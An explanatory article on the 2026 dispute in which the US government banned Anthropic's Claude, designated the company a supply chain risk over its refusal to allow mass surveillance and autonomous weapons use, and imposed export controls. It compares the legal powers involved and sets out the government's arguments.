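# Government action against AI companies over safety policy, military use and surveillance

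## What happened between Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a legal finding that buying from a supplier could expose government systems to sabotage or subversion. The government later placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, requiring official permission before they could reach foreign places or persons.

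The ban and the blacklisting followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The export controls came after a report of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The dispute raises the questions of who decides how the state may use a privately built model and how to tell a real security reason from a political one. On the second question, two federal courts have applied different statutes to much the same events and reached opposite results.

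The two sides mostly agree on the order of events. Judge Rita Lin's judgment of August 27 in the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), begins with a long statement of facts that neither side disputes, except where she notes otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has also gone by "Department of War" since an executive order of September 2025.

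### Usage policies and Claude Gov

A usage policy is the set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a developer's model. Anthropic also limits its commercial models by training Claude to follow certain values and by running safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy does not itself detect or prevent violations, so a customer might break the contract without the developer ever finding out.

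Claude Gov refers to the versions of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security customers. According to the California court, these versions carry only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt and cannot change what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts.

The military got access to Claude largely through other companies. By November 2024 Anthropic had partnered with Palantir, a data-analysis firm with a large defense business, and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, both of which already had security authorization to serve federal agencies. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude that year, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov on partners' platforms. It was these partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work.

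That policy was looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions at the center of the dispute. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September opinion of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, illustrates lethal autonomous warfare. Claude would itself pick out an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for attack were met, and launch the weapon.

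### An earlier case: Google and Project Maven

Google had an earlier dispute with the Pentagon over Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used machine learning to sort through drone footage. Google was one of the project's contractors. In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. That June, the company told staff it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

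The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers and did not penalize Google. Palantir became the main contractor, and its Maven Smart System later used Claude. Unlike Google, which wanted to leave the project, Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the military but exclude two uses.

### Anthropic's standing in 2025

By the summer of 2025 Anthropic was a trusted supplier. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that vets contractors, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In June the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up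 to $200 million. In August Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

The two restrictions applied the whole time, and the California court found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk in Anthropic before March 2, 2026. The only operational complaint that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

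Relations with the White House were worse. Anthropic had lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and had hired several officials from the Biden administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into supporting rules that would suit Anthropic.

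### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon made the deployment conditional on Anthropic removing every usage restriction and accepting an "any lawful use" clause (also written "all lawful uses"), which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for any purpose the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two.

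Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei argued that Claude was not safe for either use, while the Pentagon maintained that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful operations. Lin describes the private exchange as respectful throughout, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Michael later said in a sworn declaration, however, that at a meeting on December 4 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

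On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring the clause in any Pentagon contract for AI services. The argument also became public. Amodei published a long essay that month on the dangers of AI, including its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

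In February Axios reported that the military had used Claude in its operation in Venezuela. The government has since told the courts that during active operations an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned how the military was using the technology. Lin's account does not identify the operation. She notes that the record does not make clear what worried the executive, that Michael pointed to no attempt to stop the use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to what appears to be the same episode, saying that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use left the Pentagon uncertain that Claude would perform when needed.

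### The February 24 meeting

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was insecure or open to tampering.

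The meeting ended with a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, for Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

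Amodei responded publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on his social media platform, Truth Social, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." Agencies that depended on it, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to strong-arm the Pentagon, and he threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

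A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X, directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." As written, the ban covered far more than military work, so a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Hegseth wrote that the decision was final.

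The same day, the General Services Administration announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Shortly after that, the United States went to war with Iran.

### The March designations and the two lawsuits

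At that point the designation existed only as a social media post. The following week, on March 2, Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under section 3252, a procurement statute that covers the military's national security systems, and section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

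The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. According to the D.C. Circuit's April 8 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), after its section 4713 determination the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began to remove Claude from its systems, and told its other contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Those contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. Amodei said publicly on March 5 that the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers would be unaffected.

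Anthropic sued in California on March 9 to challenge the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. It also filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit that day, because challenges under section 4713 go straight to that court.

### What followed

The government kept dealing with Anthropic while fighting it in court. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access to its new Mythos model to strengthen their cyber defenses. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before the announcement, and on April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. The government imposed the export controls two months later.

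In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Washington case moved quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running docket summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, covers it from the March petition through oral argument on May 19 to Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

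| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 26 | The California court issues a preliminary injunction against the February 27 orders and the section 3252 designation. |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation but speeds up the case. |
| June | The government places export controls on Anthropic's newest models. |
| August 27 | The California court rules the February 27 orders and the section 3252 designation unlawful. |
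| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and the order that kept military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. After the two rulings, however, the section 4713 designation remains in effect, and it is enough by itself to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

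The rehearing request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

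## The legal powers a government can use against an AI developer

US officials have seven main powers to use against an AI developer, including the section 4713 designation that keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. These range in severity from an agency buying from another company to the government ordering the developer to supply it or forbidding the developer to serve foreigners. Most come from federal purchasing law, so they control only what the government and its suppliers buy for government work.

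### Ending a contract

An agency can drop a supplier without making a security finding. Procurement regulations let it end a contract "for convenience" whenever it judges this to be in the government's interest, and for cause if the supplier breaks the terms. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the D.C. Circuit, lists other routine tools. An agency can order changes within a contract's general scope, negotiate with a prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract) to remove a subcontractor, or refuse new work to a company it finds not "responsible", for instance because of poor business ethics.

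Anthropic has a reason to make this list long, since it argues in part that Hegseth skipped gentler measures. But both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, as the California court noted in its August judgment, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's lawyers argued that ordinary tools would not cover Anthropic when it was a subcontractor on other companies' projects. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this concern in his risk memorandum, and that the regulations seem to cover subcontractors.

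Ending a contract binds only the parties to it. A supplier who thinks an agency acted wrongly can submit a claim for money to the contracting officer, then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

### Writing conditions into contracts

An agency can also set terms that every bidder must accept, as Hegseth did with "any lawful use" in January. In June a presidential memorandum added another term. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum requires vendors to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that the military depends on.

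The government doesn't have to give an individual supplier a hearing on such a contract term, because the supplier can decline to bid. A bidder who thinks a term is unlawful can protest to the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, or to the Court of Federal Claims. A term can still affect a developer that has no contract with the Pentagon. For example, a prime contractor that has promised the Pentagon every lawful use of a system built on Claude needs the same rights from Anthropic.

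### Debarment

Debarment shuts a company out of new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years. The causes listed in the regulations include fraud, bribery, antitrust offenses and serious breaches of earlier contracts, and a general clause covers other conduct that casts doubt on a contractor's responsibility. Openly refusing a proposed contract term is not a listed cause. An agency's debarring official decides after giving the company written reasons and normally 30 days to answer. The company is blocked from new awards as soon as debarment is proposed. A debarment by one agency applies across the executive branch, and the company can challenge it in a federal district court.

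Other contractors also may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, unless it is for off-the-shelf commercial products or they have a compelling reason.

Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that the regulations allow exclusion for the government's protection but "not for purposes of punishment." Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.

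### Section 3252

Section 3252 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, lets the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force exclude a supplier from certain purchases. Congress passed the original version in the defense authorization act for 2011, out of concern that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack.

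A supply chain risk triggers this power. Congress defined this risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a covered system, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, at any stage from design to maintenance, so as to spy on the system, deny its use, or disrupt or degrade its operation. It did not define "adversary." A covered system is a national security system, which Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, describes as one used for intelligence or cryptologic work, to command military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon.

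Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials. He must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also send the relevant committees of Congress a summary of the risk assessment and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

The procedure was stricter until December 2024. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer had to recommend the step jointly, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced these requirements with the duty to consult. According to the California court, the Pentagon's regulations still call for the intelligence assessment. In Anthropic's case, the risk memorandum came from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

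A secretary who has made these findings can exclude the supplier from bidding if it fails certain qualification standards or scores badly on supply chain risk. The secretary can also direct a contractor to exclude the supplier from subcontracts for covered systems.

Section 3252 gives the supplier no right to a warning or a reply. The secretary may also withhold his reasons, and if he does, neither the Government Accountability Office nor any federal court may review what he did under that authority. Endrias and Rozenshtein give three reasons this bar may not prevent review: it applies only when the secretary has limited disclosure, it may protect only the decision to withhold information, and courts can usually hear constitutional claims despite such clauses. The Pentagon filed its whole record on the California court's public docket. Lin also held that the Fifth Amendment nonetheless entitled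 Anthropic, as an American company with a large federal business, to notice and a chance to reply before the designation.

### Section 4713 and its urgency exception

Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. The head of any executive agency can use it, and it covers all information technology, including cloud services, whether or not the technology serves a national security system. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "any person" may sabotage the technology, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it, so as to surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate its use.

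Congress used the words "any person" and "manipulate" in section 4713, where section 3252 has "an adversary" and "subvert". The California court read section 3252 as covering covert hostile acts, while the D.C. Circuit held that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude could support a finding of risk under section 4713.

In the ordinary case an agency goes through four steps before it can exclude anyone:

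1. Its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action against a significant supply chain risk.
2. The agency tells the supplier and gives as much of the basis as security allows. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
3. The agency head considers the response, consults the chief information security officer, and finds in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
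4. The agency notifies Congress.

Under the urgency exception, if the agency head determines that "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise" of the power, he can make the written finding before notifying the supplier, and exclude the supplier within the next 60 days. He must tell Congress within seven days of the exclusion. As soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent interest, he must also notify the supplier, promptly consider its arguments and make any appropriate changes to his finding. He may depart from the normal steps only as far as the urgent interest requires, but Congress did not define "urgent", and he needs no approval from outside the agency before he acts.

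Hegseth used this exception, and Anthropic did not get the full written determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. The company argues that no emergency existed, since the Pentagon had known of Anthropic's usage limits for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The D.C. Circuit rejected the company's due process claim, holding that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

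A supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear the challenge. The agency head must review each determination every year. An agency may not use the power solely because a supplier has foreign owners. The power expires at the end of 2033.

A section 4713 order covers only the purchases of the agency that issues it. A wider ban requires section 1323 of the same Act, under which an interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, recommends an exclusion. The Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence can each order the exclusion for their own part of the government. Endrias and Rozenshtein conclude that a ban covering every agency would require orders from all three. Anthropic fears that its section 4713 designation could start this process, because the Pentagon has a seat on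 the council.

### The Defense Production Act

While the powers described so far take business away from a developer, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defense and to fill it before other customers' orders. Presidents have delegated this power to agencies. The Commerce Department writes most of the rules for industry, and the Pentagon places many of the orders. The company gets no hearing before it receives an order. Willful refusal is a crime, and the government can ask a federal district court to enforce an order.

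In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering provisions to require developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hegseth's threat of February 24 went further, because he wanted Claude without the two restrictions. It is unclear whether he could have used the Act to get it. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, so it could have argued that the two restrictions were regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic already varied its policy from customer to customer, and that the power to compel a supplier means little if the supplier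 can defeat it with its own terms. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, since the rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has had to decide.

### Export controls on a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, administered by the Commerce Department, is the main civilian statute on export controls and covers goods, software and technology. Officials can act when they judge that an item's release would harm national security or foreign policy, either by publishing a rule or by sending a letter to a single company. They do not have to give the company a hearing first.

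Export controls also apply within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or refugee. How the rule applies to a hosted model is less settled. The Commerce Department's older guidance on cloud computing treated remote use of software on an American server as a service rather than an export of the software, and a person who sends Claude a prompt never receives the model.

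The first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model was in June 2026, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for companies that use the models. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual court review of agency action. A developer can still sue in federal district court, but mainly by arguing that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers under the Act.

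### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Notice to the developer | Whom it binds | Where to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | The government's interest, or a breach | Contracting officer | Notice of termination | The parties | Board of contract appeals or Court of Federal Claims |
| Contract conditions | A policy choice | President or agency head | None individually | Companies that want the work | Government Accountability Office or Court of Federal Claims |
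| Debarment | Fraud, serious breach or similar misconduct | Agency debarring official | Written reasons, normally 30 days to reply | All federal agencies, and contractors giving out larger subcontracts | Federal district court |
| Section 3252 | Risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | None under the statute | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Federal district court, unless the secretary limits disclosure |
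| Section 4713 | Risk of sabotage or manipulation by "any person" | Agency head | 30 days to reply, or a later reply if urgent | The agency and its contractors, for information technology | D.C. Circuit only |
| Defense Production Act | A national defense need | President or a delegate | The order itself | The developer | Federal district court |
| Export control | Harm to national security or foreign policy | Commerce Department | The rule or letter itself | The developer and anyone who passes the item on | Federal district court, on narrow grounds |

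### A contractor with two uses for Claude

Suppose an engineering company uses Claude to summarize intelligence reports for a military command under a Pentagon contract, and also to run its own payroll.

A contractor that uses Claude for a Pentagon project and for payroll can continue both uses if the Pentagon only ends its own contract with Anthropic. To remove Claude from the project, the Pentagon would have to change the contractor's contract. Under an "any lawful use" condition, the contractor must either obtain Claude on those terms for the project or switch to another model. If an agency debars Anthropic, the contractor cannot give Anthropic a new subcontract above $45,000 for the project unless Claude counts as an off-the-shelf product. In each case, the contractor can still use Claude for payroll.

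A section 3252 order removes Claude from a system for intelligence reports, because that is a national security system. The order would not apply to a repair schedule for office buildings or to payroll. Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* notes that the definition of a national security system excludes routine business applications, including payroll, so even the Pentagon could keep using Claude to pay its own staff. Pentagon procurement rules also exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract.

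A section 4713 order can remove Claude from either kind of project, because both involve information technology. It still does not cover payroll, and both sides agree on this. The government told the D.C. Circuit that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". ASIS International's *Legal Report* quotes Amodei saying that the designation cannot limit uses of Claude unrelated to those contracts. The order may cover payroll if the payroll system handles sensitive but unclassified government information, since section 4713 also applies to processing such information on private systems.

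The Defense Production Act would not forbid the company from doing anything, but its payroll work might be delayed if the government's orders used up Anthropic's computing capacity. Of the seven powers, only export controls would directly restrict the payroll work. If the Commerce Department put the model under export controls, a payroll clerk in Ohio with only a foreign passport and a work visa could not use it without a license, while an American colleague could. If the developer could not tell the two apart, it might have to switch the model off for both, as Anthropic did in June.

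The ban on all business with Anthropic in Hegseth's February 27 post would have ended both uses. The government later conceded in California that no statute authorized this part of his order. Congress can pass such a rule, and did so against Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019 bars agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment as a substantial part of any system, even if the system is unrelated to government work.

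### Earlier targets

No company is publicly known to have faced an order under section 3252 or section 4713 before 2026. The one reported use of the wider 2018 Act was against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported ties to Russia. That order was issued under section 1323, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). The Director of National Intelligence published it in September 2025, effective July 11. It has no end date and covers only intelligence community contracts and systems for an especially sensitive class of intelligence, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduces the official entry, which extends the order to Acronis's subsidiaries and affiliates.

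Some accounts say the Pentagon had used section 3252 against other companies before Anthropic. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) names Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and Huawei. This appears to be a mistake, because Just Security found no public record of any designation under the section, and the known measures against both companies relied on other laws. According to a Lawfare article, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security moved to remove Kaspersky's products from federal networks in 2017 under a network security law. Congress banned Huawei in section 889. However, the Pentagon doesn't have to publish its section 3252 designations, so it may have made an earlier one in secret.

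### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Constantin infers that a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, and no designation to challenge. That is true under the AI Act, but a separate defense procurement law, Directive 2009/81/EC, resembles the American supply chain statutes. It lets a member state exclude a bidder it finds too unreliable to rule out risks to national security, even on secret evidence, and the bidder can seek review in that state. For civilian models, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

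China's laws leave a developer much less room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it orders a mobilization. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require security assessments for services offered to the public that can sway opinion, and let regulators suspend a service that breaks the rules. A company can sue over many official decisions, but the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in areas such as national defense.

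## The government's case that suppliers should not limit lawful military use

The Pentagon holds that a company selling AI to the military should not choose which lawful operations its product serves. Officials tend to give several reasons for this without distinguishing them, but some justify much stronger action against a supplier than others.

### The January 9 memorandum

Hegseth turned the position into policy in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). Most of it is about adopting AI quickly. He wants commercial models available to three million military and civilian staff, and each vendor's newest model in service within 30 days of its public release. One of seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target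 to striking it). Hegseth tells commanders to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave exactly as people intend.

Hegseth writes, in a passage on what "responsible AI" should mean, that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gives the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract for AI services.

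The memorandum names no company and gives almost no argument for the clause. The published text cites no operation that a usage policy had hindered, and Hegseth does not suggest in it that vendors who keep their limits are a security threat. Officials gave their arguments later, mostly after Anthropic had refused.

### Who answers for the use of force

Officials' most common argument is about democracy. In his February 27 post, which the Northern District of California reproduced in full, Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options, according to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026). Todd Blanche,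 the acting attorney general, made the point in constitutional terms after the D.C. Circuit's April order. "Military authority and operational control" belong to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, he wrote in a post quoted by Fox News (2026), and "not a tech company."

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war or outlaw a weapon, but neither can remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The argument also holds whether or not his two restrictions are wise. Suppose another supplier thought the United States should stay out of any war over Taiwan, and its terms banned the use of its model in one. Many people who like Anthropic's restrictions would object to that one. They would find it hard to explain why only Anthropic may set limits, except that they agree with the limits it chose.

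The weak point in the government's case is the word "veto", which Hegseth used in his post and in the February 24 meeting. A supplier's usage policy restricts only the use of its own product, and only by customers who have agreed to the terms. The military had used Claude on such terms since 2024 and was free to buy a different model.

Joel Thayer makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says it cannot expect to profit from being built into the military's systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations." His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill argues more sharply in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government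 authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) that Anthropic wants to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it."

Anthropic's two restrictions were in its military terms from the beginning, and the Pentagon asked to change the arrangement. The government's complaint would be strong against a company that made itself hard to replace and then added conditions.

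The appeal to democracy also constrains the officials who make it. Congress is elected too, and it wrote the statutes that define when a defense secretary may exclude a supplier. A secretary who goes beyond those statutes can't justify doing so by citing accountability to voters.

### Depending on a tool whose maker may object

On the All-In podcast on March 6, Michael traced the rupture to the discovery of how much the military relied on Claude. According to Fortune's (2026) account, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The extent of the reliance shocked the Pentagon. *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic* (Gairola, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on the same podcast, "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle."

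Even a commander who trusts a vendor's good faith can worry about depending on its model. Staff who have built their intelligence work around one model can't replace it on the night of an operation. If the vendor has restricted certain uses, someone has to decide whether the operation involves one of them, and a military lawyer who isn't sure may have to not allow the model to be used. Thayer argues that a vendor's power to withhold or condition access creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage."

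Michael's best example concerns Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense program, which is meant to put American weapons in space. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, a debate over the program preceded the dispute, and Michael came to see the company's restrictions as an irrational obstacle. In the scenario he described, reported by The Republic, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to tell by eye what to aim at. He said an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space against an object that was already attacking. In February, according to Breaking Defense (2026), he had raised the similar case of a drone swarm approaching a base faster than people can react.

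Michael has also sworn that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to a restriction. If so, the 90-second case is very hard for Anthropic to answer, since nobody could get permission from San Francisco before the missile arrived. But Michael was describing a hypothetical attack and a system that hasn't been built. The restriction on autonomous weapons might one day hinder missile defense, and a buyer could reasonably plan for that now by choosing another model for that work.

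The evidence that Anthropic ever disrupted a real operation is thinner. The D.C. Circuit found that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion." Michael wrote in his March 2 risk memorandum that Anthropic questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations", but he said on a podcast that the company put its question to Palantir after the raid. If both accounts describe the same episode, the question came too late to interrupt the raid, although it could still have made commanders nervous about the next one.

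That kind of nervousness is a good reason to find a second supplier. The January memorandum already orders program managers to build AI systems from parts they can swap "at commercial velocity", and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, so it did depend on Claude in the short run.

### Rules that already bind the military

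Officials also say that Anthropic's restrictions guard against things the military is barred from doing or does not want to do. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted was illegal, and did not want AI weapons that operate "without human involvement." Michael told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had been issuing regulations on autonomy for years. In an interview with Pirate Wires, he described layers of policies and safety tests, some of them from outside bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, and called the Pentagon "the biggest bureaucracy in the world." In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he said that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic compromises and argued, "You have to trust your military to do the right thing."

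In its strongest form, the government's argument is that any restriction Anthropic sets either matches the law and adds nothing, or goes further than the law, in which case a company is making a rule that Congress has declined to make.

Anthropic accepts that its limits rule out some lawful uses but denies that this is a problem, because in Amodei's view the law has not "caught up" with AI. People also often agree by contract to do less than the law allows, and if the Pentagon wants neither use, it gives up little by saying so in a contract. The government's best reply is that "mass surveillance" has no clear boundary, so a supplier with the phrase in its contract can argue about borderline cases while the work is going on.

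The Pentagon may also want at least one of these uses. About a week after Parnell's statement, Michael asked for a partner who would "work with me on autonomous" and described a missile interception in which no person could pick out the target. Their remarks are consistent only if "human involvement" can mean less than a person approving each shot, such as an officer switching the system on and watching it.

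Internal policy is a weaker guarantee than a statute because the Pentagon can change it. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. The obstacles he lists include testing, certification and any other policy that slows the fielding of AI. He neither mentions nor exempts the rules on autonomous weapons.

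### Limits that could grow

A supplier allowed to set two limits today might want five next year. The company writes its own usage policy, and under the January memorandum the Pentagon would adopt new models almost as soon as they were released, giving the company a chance to reconsider its limits each time.

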